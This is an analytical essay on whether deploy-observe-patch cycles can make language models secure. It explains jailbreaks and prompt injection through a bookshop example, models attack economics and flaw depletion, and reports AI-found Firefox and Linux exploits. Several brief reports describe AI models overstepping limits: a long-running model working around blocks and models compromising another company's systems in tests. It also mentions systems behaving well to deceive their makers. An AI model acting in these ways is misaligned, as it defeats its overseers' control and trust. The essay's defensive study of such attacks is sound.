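# Whether learning about security through deployment works when attacks cost almost nothing

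## The argument for learning from deployment and the conditions it needs

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing an AI system in stages, watching how people use and abuse it, and changing it in response. Many AI developers defend the practice as a way to improve security. Used for that purpose, it is a cycle of deploying a system, observing the attacks on it, and patching it so that those attacks fail. Software companies have worked this way for decades. Language models are a hard case for this approach because an attack on one is usually just text. Trying such an attack costs a fraction of a cent, and copying one that works costs nothing.

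A language model is a program that developers train on a huge amount of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers also connect models to email, web browsers and other software so that the models can act for users.

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant built on such a model. The assistant chats with customers, reads the shop's email and recommends titles, and its developer has trained it never to give away the ending of a novel. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as a customer's message that gets the assistant to reveal an ending. A universal jailbreak works across most requests in a field, so in the shop it would reveal nearly every ending. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email or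 web page, that make it act against its user's interests. For example, a publisher might email the shop a catalogue containing a line of white type on a white background that tells the assistant to push that publisher's books. The staff would not see the line, and if the assistant followed it, customers would get recommendations the shop never chose.

A patch is any change the developer makes to stop an attack, and some patches stop far more attacks than others. An instance fix stops one observed attack and close copies of it. For example, the shop could block the customer's exact wording and anything close to it. A class fix changes the design to remove a whole kind of attack, including attacks nobody has seen. For a novel not yet published, the shop could keep the last chapter out of the files the assistant can read, so that no wording will get it. Web developers have a class fix for SQL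 injection, in which a visitor's input runs as a database command.

A repair can fix a known flaw and also protect against similar flaws that nobody has found yet. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. In an AI service that processed video, the team found an outdated component through which a malicious file could reach the service's internal resources. The service's engineers updated the component to fix that flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access to protect against others like it. The weakness was in ordinary software, however, and isolating a video decoder is much easier than isolating a language model from the text it has to read.

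### What the proponents argue

In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers use its GPT-3 model through an interface that let their software send text to the model and receive its answers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) said that deployment had taught the company "far more than would have been possible through research alone". The paper's details make this claim more persuasive. The company had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation and malware, but then caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including racist role-play and spam for dubious medical products.

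OpenAI capped the length of its model's output because it expected propagandists to want long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. This would have been hard to learn in a laboratory because it depended on what people outside the company wanted.

OpenAI's later statement of principle, *How we think about safety and alignment*, ties learning from deployment to a view of how AI progresses. If powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could only rehearse for it by treating weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI says it did when it held back GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. Developers can then learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

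*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the most recent detailed example. In limited internal use, a model trained to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews a whole course of action instead of one step at a time. It then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention.

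Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft make a more economic argument. They start from the premise that no system is foolproof, and cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing some output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. Training can therefore make jailbreaks harder but not impossible, so they argue for raising the cost of a successful attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker would gain. They propose to do this through break-fix cycles, repeated rounds of attack and repair until the system withstands a wide range of attacks, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. They concede that the "cost of jailbreaking most models is low" at present, but predict that prompt injection will follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. Buffer overflows were widespread in the early 2000s,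 and layered defences and safer design have since largely brought them under control.

OpenAI and Microsoft's team make different claims. OpenAI's accounts show a developer finding problems and fixing them, which is real learning, but none of them gives the price of an attack before and after a fix. Microsoft's team says that price is what matters and offers a forecast about it.

### Accidents and adversaries

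OpenAI's trouble with its long-running model involved no outside attacker. The model kept trying when something blocked it and sometimes found a way around, so it was less passive than a mechanical part that wears out. But nobody was studying OpenAI's fixes between rounds to defeat them.

That matters because accidents do not adapt. Suppose the bookshop's assistant has ten flaws, and each trips up one customer in a thousand by chance. Repairing nine cuts the rate of accidents by 90%, from about ten per thousand customers to one. But an adaptive attacker, who studies the current defence and changes the attack to suit it, will look for the tenth flaw, and the nine repairs only make that search longer. The harm from a determined attacker therefore depends mostly on whichever remaining flaw takes the least effort to exploit, rather than on the sum of the remaining flaws, as it does with accidents.

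Learning from accidents is still worthwhile. Bullwinkel and colleagues test with ordinary users in mind as well as hostile ones, and they think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches someone who didn't ask for it. But a developer cannot take a falling accident rate as evidence that attackers are having a harder time.

### Five conditions

The argument needs a finishing line, and "no attack ever succeeds" is one that its own proponents rule out. Acceptable security is a more reasonable line: a state in which the expected loss from attacks stays below a level fixed in advance. In symbols, with *N* attempts a year, a chance *p* that each succeeds and an average loss *D* per success, the requirement is

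*N* × *p* × *D* ≤ *L*

where *L* is the level somebody chose beforehand. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim, is only *p*. If a patch halves *p* while attackers, who pay almost nothing per try, triple *N*, the expected loss rises by half.

For deploy, observe and patch to bring a system under that line and keep it there, five things have to hold.

**A developer must notice an attack before it can patch the weakness.** A person who jailbreaks a model for private use has no reason to report it, and the victim of a prompt injection may never learn why the assistant behaved oddly. In 2022, OpenAI asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect. A developer can test this condition by planting its own attacks and counting how many its monitors report. The condition fails if a large share of successful attacks go unnoticed or come to light only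 through complaints from victims or researchers.

**A fix must cover more than the attack that led to it.** This is harder for language models than for ordinary software, where an engineer can usually reproduce a flaw and explain it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when a prompt draws harmful output from a model, the red team may not know how often that prompt works, why it works, or which other prompts would do the same. The developer is then likely to produce a fix that blocks only that instance. This condition isn't met if attackers can regain their old success rate by lightly rewording the blocked prompts.

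Learning from deployment needs the supply of flaws to shrink, because even broad fixes achieve little if new flaws appear as fast as old ones are removed. This condition may not hold. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks. They also observe that larger models can read disguised instructions that smaller ones can't, so improving a model may give attackers a new way in. OpenAI likewise treats lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. Evidence against the condition would be a long series of searches, each with equal effort and skill, in which the later searches found as many serious flaws as the earlier ones.

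**Attacks become unprofitable.** The return on attack is the attacker's gain divided by the attacker's cost. When it falls below one, attacking is no longer worthwhile for anyone doing it for money. The earlier conditions are supposed to bring this about by making flaws scarcer, so that the next one costs more to find. If the ratio stays well above one after many rounds of patching, the cycle has fixed flaws without making attacks unprofitable. The ratio can also fall for reasons unrelated to patching, such as better policing, in which case the system may be acceptably secure, but not because of the cycle.

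**Losses before a fix arrives are tolerable.** Defenders learn from attacks that succeed, so somebody has to bear the harm those attacks do. That is acceptable for spoiled novels, but not where one success could do damage that no later patch can undo. In such cases an average like *N* × *p* × *D* is a poor guide, because it can look modest until the disaster happens. The argument fails if even one loss exceeds the tolerable level before the fix arrives.

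The current dispute is sharpest over this last condition. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches and helped draft its framework for severe risks. After resigning, he wrote in October 2026 that "the time for trial and error is over" and called for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In the same essay, Robinson acknowledged that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

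Robinson and OpenAI are closer on the principle than the headlines suggest. OpenAI had already accepted that the risks of some future model might outweigh its benefits, and that it might then release the model only to trusted users or in constrained settings. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The following month, the company acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models had compromised another company's systems during internal tests. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out layers of defence that begin with containment during research, well before release. Robinson and OpenAI disagree about how much care the company takes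 in practice, and about how soon trial and error becomes too harmful.

### What an attack costs

"Attacks cost almost nothing" is true of part of an attack. An attacker faces five kinds of cost, and they behave differently.

Finding a working attack takes time and some skill, and the attacker has to find another whenever a patch blocks the old one. For language models, the effort required is often modest. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. They add that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely than those generated by algorithms. Attackers can copy these jailbreaks instead of finding their own.

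Attempting an attack is the cheap part, because each additional attempt costs the attacker only the price of sending some text to a model. The developer has some control over this cost, since quotas and rate limits make it slower to send text in bulk. OpenAI used both from its early days with GPT-3.

Delivering an attack means getting its text in front of the right model. This is trivial for a jailbreak, because the attacker types it. A prompt injection has to reach someone else's assistant, perhaps past a spam filter, and the assistant has to open it while able to do something the attacker wants.

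Profiting means turning a successful attack into money or something else the attacker wants. In one exercise, Microsoft's team jailbroke a model and connected it to speech software to show how a phone scam could run automatically. A criminal with that system would still have to reach people who answer, persuade them to send money, and collect it in a way the bank doesn't reverse.

Bullwinkel and colleagues count the law among the ways to raise the cost of an attack. But the expected punishment is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, so the law does little to deter an anonymous attacker abroad, who is unlikely to be caught.

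A made-up example shows how much the later steps can matter. Suppose the bookshop's assistant can issue $10 vouchers to unhappy customers. An attacker spends $200 worth of time finding a wording that gets an undeserved voucher once in every 20 attempts. Ten thousand attempts at a tenth of a cent each cost $10 and yield 500 vouchers with a face value of $5,000. But the shop ties each voucher to an account with a verified payment card. A fresh account costs the attacker $4, and buyers of second-hand vouchers, who know what they are buying, pay $3. The example assumes free delivery and ignores punishment.

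| | Accounts cost $4 | Accounts cost $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of 500 vouchers | +$1,500 | +$1,500 |
| 500 accounts | −$2,000 | −$500 |
| 10,000 attempts | −$10 | −$10 |
| Finding the wording | −$200 | −$200 |
| Result | −$710 | +$790 |
| Return on attack | 0.68 | 2.1 |

With accounts at $4, the attacker loses money on every voucher. Making the attempts free would save only $10, and a better jailbreak would add a dollar of loss for each extra success. An attacker who worked this out would stop after the first voucher. The shop therefore has acceptable security against this person even though its assistant is still easy to jailbreak. But that security depends entirely on the price of accounts. If somebody starts selling them for $1, the same attack on the unpatched assistant earns $790.

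The example also assumes that the attacker wants money. Someone who attacks out of spite or curiosity, or on behalf of a government, does not need to sell anything, so a barrier to profiting may not deter them. Such a barrier also does not help when the attacker wants the model's answer itself, such as dangerous instructions.

Defenders also need staff and computing for monitoring, they have to test each patch, and any filter they use will block some legitimate messages or requests (false positives). OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards for the long-running model deliberately conservative, then had to keep tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Defenders bear these burdens across all traffic, most of it innocent, whereas any number of people can copy a working attack for free.

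### When problems stay hidden

The best-known general objection to learning by trial and error comes from research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that if people can see the problems and work through them one by one, they can probably fix them or at least avoid making them worse. He concludes that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly worlds where this process fails, and that those are the ones that deserve attention.

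Wentworth lists two familiar ways for the loop to break. Capabilities may jump so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or a system may behave well in order to deceive its makers, so that testing finds no problems. In another, more mundane case, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs but only stop others from producing messages, and customers put up with failures that nobody at the company can see. Wentworth thinks that training a model on human approval similarly removes some faults and makes the rest harder to spot.

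Security has much the same problem. Each round of patching removes the attacks that the defender noticed, so the ones that survive are increasingly the ones its monitoring misses. A month with few detected attacks may mean that attackers have given up or become more careful. The problem is worse in security than with most software bugs because attackers have a motive to hide.

One reply to the objection is that iteration can still be useful where problems are visible, even if it fails where they are invisible. Wentworth accepts as a premise that it usually works on visible problems. Iteration can also help without fully succeeding, for example by reducing a risk by a third or exposing a failure early enough for somebody to design a better method. Whether it can work for AI alignment is still debated. A later post, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, explores whether careful iteration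 could turn a mostly controllable AI into a fully controllable one, though its author considers an attempt to build a controllable superintelligence reckless and likely to fail.

Whether a developer notices a text-based attack depends a good deal on who is attacking. Hobbyists who post their jailbreaks on a forum show the developer which attacks work, and the developer can make steady progress by patching them. Someone who finds a reliable prompt injection and uses it sparingly against a few valuable targets gives the developer very little to learn from.

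## Whether patching uses up the supply of flaws: a model and the counts

Deploying, observing and patching makes attacks unprofitable only if each round of fixes leaves fewer flaws for the next attacker to find. Decades ago, engineers working on a similar problem in safety-critical software learned that a large system averages 100,000 hours between failures only after at least 100,000 hours of testing. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson applied the mathematics behind this rule to attackers, which gives a rough idea of how much a given amount of finding and fixing flaws improves security.

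### Why the failure rate falls slowly

Suppose a program contains many flaws, and a random test has some small chance *r* of hitting any particular one. For a common flaw *r* might be one in ten, and for a rare one it might be one in a billion. A flaw escapes *t* tests in a row with a probability of about exp(−*rt*), where exp is the exponential function. Suppose also that the developer removes each flaw as soon as a test hits it. After *t* tests, a flaw's expected contribution to the failure rate is the chance that it is still there, multiplied by the chance that the next test hits it:

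*r* × exp(−*rt*)

Common flaws contribute little because testing has almost certainly removed them, and so do extremely rare ones, because hardly anybody hits them. After *t* tests, the contribution is largest, at about 0.37/*t*, for a flaw that turns up at a rate of *r* = 1/*t* per test. After a thousand tests, for example, the flaws that contribute most are those that turn up about once in a thousand tests.

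The total failure rate *E* depends on how many flaws there are of each rarity. Anderson argues that over a wide range, a large program has roughly equal numbers in each tenfold band. There are about as many flaws that turn up once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests, for example, as flaws that turn up once in 10,000 to 100,000. Adding up all their contributions gives

*E* ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* is a constant that reflects how flawed the program was to begin with. Each tenfold band holds about 2.3*K* flaws. Once testing has cleared out one band, the next, ten times rarer, becomes the main danger. Doubling the total amount of testing halves the failure rate, so every halving takes twice as much work as the one before.

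Anderson's proof, which draws on thermodynamics, shows that *E* × *t* never exceeds a constant smaller than the original number of flaws, whatever the mix of rare and common flaws. His argument that *E* × *t* stays close to that limit for most of a program's life is less rigorous, and it fails for some mixes.

His own extreme example is one of them. A system has a million flaws, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only 0.1%. All the flaws are equally hard to find, so the defender has no easy ones to remove first. About 999,000 remain, and the next attacker needs about 1,001 hours instead of 1,000, even though the defender worked a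 thousand times as long as the first attacker.

Anderson wrote the paper to settle whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. Suppose hiding the code makes every flaw five times harder to find. This slows attackers fivefold, but it also slowed the testers fivefold, so the flaws they left behind are correspondingly easier to find. The two effects cancel in the long run. A change shifts the balance only if it helps one side more than the other.

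### What deterrence would cost

The formula can also give a rough price for making attacks unprofitable. The extension that follows is not Anderson's, and its numbers are invented. After the developer has run *t* tests, an attacker succeeds about once in *t*/*K* attempts. If an attempt costs *c*, each success costs the attacker *ct*/*K* on average. Attacking stops paying when that exceeds *V*, the value of a success after the costs of delivering the attack and profiting from it. The developer therefore needs about

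*t* = *KV*/*c*

tests. With *K* = 10, *V* = $1,000 and *c* = one cent, that is a million tests. If the developer's tests also cost a cent, the bill is $10,000. If they cost $5 each, perhaps because a person has to read every result, the bill is $5 million.

| | Tests needed | Bill at the attacker's price per attempt | Bill at $5 per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 million | $10,000 | $5 million |
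| Attempts cost a tenth of a cent | 10 million | $10,000 | $50 million |
| Only one fix in ten holds | 10 million | $100,000 | $50 million |
| Attackers use each success 100 times | 100 million | $1 million | $500 million |

Cheap attempts alone don't determine whether learning through deployment works. When attempts become ten times cheaper, the developer needs ten times as many tests, but its bill stays at $10,000 if each test also becomes ten times cheaper. Cheap attempts become a problem for the developer if its tests stay expensive, its fixes don't hold, or many people can reuse one working attack, as they can when it is a piece of text.

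In deployment, outsiders also do a lot of the testing. Anderson points out that tens of thousands of beta testers, who volunteer to try software before its full release, soon do more testing than a few dozen paid staff. Attackers test the system too, and the developer learns from every successful attack it notices. In the starting case, if the developer noticed every success and fixed the flaw for good before anyone copied the attack, about 69 successful attacks would cut the success rate from one in 100 attempts to one in 100,000. If it noticed only one success in ten, the same drop would take about 690.

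### Counts from older software

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, presented in 2004, Eric Rescorla looked for evidence that the supply of flaws in real software shrinks and found very little. Using a public index of known security flaws, he plotted how many people discovered in each of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, as it aged. None showed a reliable decline. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the four years he examined, only those from 1999 showed a clear fall in discoveries. When he pooled all the data in a way that exaggerated the decline, the supply halved in about two and a half years, but he could not rule out that it wasn't shrinking at all.

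Rescorla drew an uncomfortable conclusion. Announcing a flaw along with its fix tells every attacker about it, and many users take months to install the fix. Keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker later finds the same flaw. Announcing it therefore reduces intrusions only if

*p* × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

where *p* is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, private harm is the damage done while only a few attackers know of it, and public harm is the damage after everyone does. If flaws are so plentiful that hardly anybody finds the same one twice, *p* is tiny and the announcement mostly creates attacks.

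This part of Rescorla's argument applies less to a language model that runs on its developer's own computers. The developer can change the model for every user at once without explaining what it fixed, and Rescorla accepted that fixing flaws without disclosing them changes the calculation. The argument applies fully to models that anyone can download, because the developer can't make people replace their copies.

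Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) challenged Rescorla's finding with better data on a more favourable case. It studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and used its source code history to find when each flaw appeared. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the earliest version studied. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

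The decline was real but slow. Of the old flaws that were found, half took more than two and a half years to find. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set, and the longer record corrected that estimate. Ozment and Schechter tried seven standard reliability models, and only one fitted acceptably. In that model the discovery rate is inversely proportional to elapsed time plus a constant, which is essentially Anderson's formula. The fitted rate was 0.051 old flaws a day at the start and 0.024 at the end. If total effort stayed constant, finding one of these flaws took about twice as much work after seven and a half years. Doubling an attacker's costs would deter one who was barely breaking even, but not one who was making ten times what they spent.

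Such a slow decline is easy to miss in noisy data, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. In a later version of his paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson judged Rescorla's figures consistent with the very slow improvement his own model predicts.

A more basic problem with all these counts, which Ozment and Schechter acknowledge, is that nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws. A count can rise because people look harder, as happened with OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read data from the memory of other people's servers. Work on the project then increased sharply, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 flaws, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). The low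 count before Heartbleed would have wrongly suggested that the library was secure.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. The density of known flaws fell in both, mostly because developers kept repairing inherited code. New code was not reliably safer than old. Shi and colleagues point out that recent versions may also appear to have fewer flaws than they do because people have had less time to search them.

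Google has reduced the supply of new flaws in Android, its phone operating system, as well as patching old ones. Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in languages that prevent most memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, such as a buffer overflow. The team left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws then fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024) and to below 20% in 2025 (Google, 2025). Google found about a thousand times fewer of these flaws per line in code written in Rust, one of the safer languages, than in Android's C and C++ code.

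Patching contributed to this improvement by removing flaws from code as it aged. Google calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. The calculation assumes that a fixed fraction of the remaining flaws disappears each year, which is much more optimistic about old code than *K*/*t*. But Google judged patching, defences against exploitation and active searching to be insufficient for this kind of flaw as long as programmers kept adding new ones. The Android record is therefore good evidence that a class fix combined with patching works, but rather poor evidence that patching alone does.

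### AI-assisted searches in 2026

In 2026 the price of searching for flaws fell abruptly. Early in the year, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code in two weeks. It produced 112 reports, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, accepted 22 of them as security flaws, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found in that evaluation, according to Mozilla's statement in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla classed 180 of them as high severity.

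Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all" (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*). If he is right, patching can use up the supply of flaws.

Later counts do not yet support his view. Firefox 159, released in October, fixed another 167 flaws, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

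The counts of 271, 167 and 81 do not establish a downward trend or an endless supply of flaws, because the searches used different tools and amounts of effort. Mozilla also changed how it counts. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that it now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw its own staff find, instead of grouping them. They warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

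Under Anderson's model, we should expect a burst of discoveries whenever search improves. A new tool that does ten times as much effective testing as everyone before it should clear out one more tenfold band of flaws, and the next such tool should clear out another of about the same size. Even if Holley is right that the number of flaws is finite, there could still be a long series of these bursts. To test his claim, Mozilla could run the same AI model with the same budget on the repaired browser every few months and publish how many serious flaws it found each time.

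Fixing seems to have kept pace with finding at Mozilla, at least in the spring. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April. Mozilla already had systems for running tests in bulk, discarding duplicates, checking patches and shipping releases, and the AI model was connected to them. The count of fixes doesn't show how many reports were still waiting.

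Pesoli and colleagues expect smaller open-source projects to struggle more, because cheap searching produces reports faster than volunteers can check them. In the first Firefox search, Mozilla read about five reports for every flaw it accepted. The researchers estimate that checking a batch of that size would take between $5,600 and $56,000 of expert time, or up to about $2,500 per accepted flaw, not including the cost of writing patches. In the invented example above, the developer makes about 69 repairs to lower the success rate from one in 100 attempts to one in 100,000. At $2,000 each, the repairs cost $138,000, compared with $10,000 for a million tests.

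Attackers can buy the same kind of search. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand Mythos runs, which produced several dozen findings, including an old flaw in OpenBSD, whose developers had been hunting for flaws since the 1990s. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, Pesoli and colleagues calculate, each finding cost at most about $400 to $800. But turning a finding into a working attack takes much more work. In a separate experiment, several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws cost about $4,000 and yielded two crude attacks, which worked only in a test version with some protections removed. By November the tools had become much better at this step. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and built 948 working exploits that give an attacker greater control of a machine.

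If both sides have equally good tools, Anderson's symmetry suggests that neither gains much in the long run. Mozilla had a head start in April because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only a few organisations. That advantage shrinks after each release, because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that another AI model, GLM 5.3, can use Firefox patches to work out attacks on copies that users haven't updated. The public harm Rescorla described would then come sooner after a patch. Mozilla has released new versions of Firefox more often since September, so users also get fixes sooner.

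### Where the model may fail for language models

Anderson says his result assumes many independent flaws, which people find at random and developers fix as soon as they are found. Browsers satisfy these assumptions only roughly, and language models may not satisfy them at all.

A model's flaws may be connected, so that attacks that look different share a cause. A memory error is in particular lines of code, and an engineer can repair those lines without touching the rest. A jailbreak works because of how training has shaped a model's billions of numbers, and nobody can identify the few at fault. If attacks do share a cause, one good fix might stop many of them, but one discovery might also lead attackers to many others.

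Anderson describes such a case in the specialised processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them, and they seemed secure. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. People learned where to look from each successful attack, whereas in the *K*/*t* model each success followed by a fix makes the next one harder.

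The flaws also may not be countable in any useful sense, because a single jailbreak can have so many variants. Anderson's ceiling on *K* is the number of flaws at the start, which is not very reassuring when that number is astronomically large. If most working variants are each very rare, the developer is like the defender with a million flaws, who can block thousands of them while barely changing the attacker's chance of finding another.

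The developer may also be unable to remove flaws one at a time. The proof assumes that a fix removes the flaw completely and that flaws never come back. Further training on one jailbreak may leave similar jailbreaks working, and may weaken a refusal that used to hold. If nine fixes in ten fail in one of these ways, the developer needs ten times as many tests, as in the table above. If each round of training brings back as many flaws as it removes, no amount of testing is enough.

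Testing may be harder too. When a test of a browser corrupts memory, other software can usually detect the error. When a language model answers a dangerous question, a person or an AI has to judge whether the answer is harmful, and a careful judgement can cost far more than the attempt did. AI judges lower that cost, but the developer also has to find and correct their mistakes.

Who does the testing also matters. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after long testing by one person, then show several flaws as soon as a second person tries it. People also search harder when they want something. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. A million similar automated prompts may therefore count for much less than a million in the formula.

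Finally, language models change faster than most mature software. After seven and a half years, 61% of OpenBSD's code was still unaltered from the first version that Ozment and Schechter studied, so early repairs remained useful. A newly trained language model doesn't carry over old lines of code in this way. Its developer can reuse past attacks for training and testing, but cannot assume that the new model will resist them or have the same remaining flaws as the old one. In the starting case, a developer that released a new model every four months and could carry over none of its earlier progress would need a million tests three times a year just to keep attackers at break-even.

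## Models of a defender who waits for attacks and then responds

Real attackers look over the defences and pick a target, and a defender can learn from their choices. Anderson's model leaves this out because it assumes attackers find flaws at random. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes the strongest formal case for waiting and then responding. It proves that a defender who starts out knowing nothing about a system's weaknesses, and learns only from attacks, can eventually do almost as well as one who knew every weakness in advance and chose the best fixed defence.

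### How the defender learns

Barth and colleagues model a system as an attack graph. Each point in the graph is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each link is a move the attacker can make from one state to another. An attack is a route through the graph from a fixed starting point, and the attacker collects a reward at each state on the way.

The defender divides a budget *B* among the links. Spending on a link never closes it, but makes it more expensive to use. If the defender spends *d* on a link, the attacker pays

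*d* / *w*

to cross it. Here *w* is the link's attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to walling off a hallway with bricks: the wider the hallway, the more bricks it takes to reach a given height. The return on attack is the total reward along a route divided by the total cost.

The example is a data centre with two links. One leads from the internet to a web server, with an attack surface of 1 and a reward of 1. The other leads from the web server to a database, where the reward is 9. The database accepts only simple commands, so its attack surface is 1/9. The returns below are for a budget of 2.

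| Spent on web server | Spent on database | Return from stopping at the web server | Return from going on to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | Unlimited, because the attack is free | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The even split is the best fixed defence, because moving money in either direction raises one of the two returns above 1.

A reactive defender has to find this split by trial and error. In each round the defender divides the budget, then the attacker sees the division and picks a route. Afterwards the defender learns which links the attacker used and how large their attack surfaces are, but never learns the rewards. The defender then moves some of the budget towards the links on that route, favouring those that are easy to defend. A link that nobody has attacked gets nothing. The adjustments get smaller as the record gets longer, so the defender doesn't overreact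 to the latest attack. Suppose there are two links, each with an attack surface of 1, and attackers have used one five times and the other twice. The defender would put about 74% of the budget on the first.

Barth and colleagues prove that the attacker's overall return against this defender is at most 1 + *α* times the return against any fixed defence, for any *α* above zero, once the number of attacks *T* satisfies

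*T* ≥ 84.5 × (1 + 1/*α*)² × *W*² × ln *n*

where *n* is the number of links and *W* is the sum of the attack surfaces of the links that leave the starting point. The proof needs units in which every attack surface is at least 1. In the data centre, that means multiplying the attack surfaces and the budget by nine, which leaves every cost unchanged and makes *W* equal to 9. The reactive defender is then certain to be within a factor of two of the best fixed defence after about 19,000 attacks, and within 10% after about 574,000.

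Those are worst-case figures, and learning may often be much faster. But Barth and colleagues also show that no reactive method can always beat this rate by much. If an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two equal links, past attacks don't help predict the next one, and the defender needs about four times as many attacks to halve the gap to the best fixed defence.

Waiting can also work better than planning. Suppose attackers can reach eight targets that are equally hard to defend, and only one is worth anything to them. A planner who doesn't know which one that is has to spread the budget evenly, so the attacker's return is eight times what it would be if the whole budget protected the valuable target. A reactive defender learns which target matters by watching where attackers go.

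### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes that the defender sees every attack, including the route it took. It also assumes that the defender can move the budget freely, as when a security chief reassigns staff from one project to another. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, because some attackers hide their attacks and money already spent on a training run can't be moved elsewhere.

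Barth and colleagues also assume that each dollar spent on a link raises the cost of every attack that uses it. They acknowledge that a single patch does nothing until it is finished and then blocks one flaw completely. But they are modeling a security chief who funds many patches at once, and they support this model with Rescorla's finding that people discover flaws at a roughly constant rate. They therefore assume the condition that a fix must cover more than the attack that led to it, and their theorem is no evidence for that condition.

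Finally, reactive defence depends on no single attack being catastrophic. Barth and colleagues say it is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks because the defender gets no later round in which to apply what it learned.

The theorem's comparison is also limited to the attacks that the reactive defender actually suffered. It calculates what those attacks would have cost the attacker under a fixed defence, so both defenders suffer the same losses by construction. But if a fixed defence had pushed the attacker's return below 1 on the first day, attackers who wanted a profit would have stayed away, and most of those losses would never have happened.

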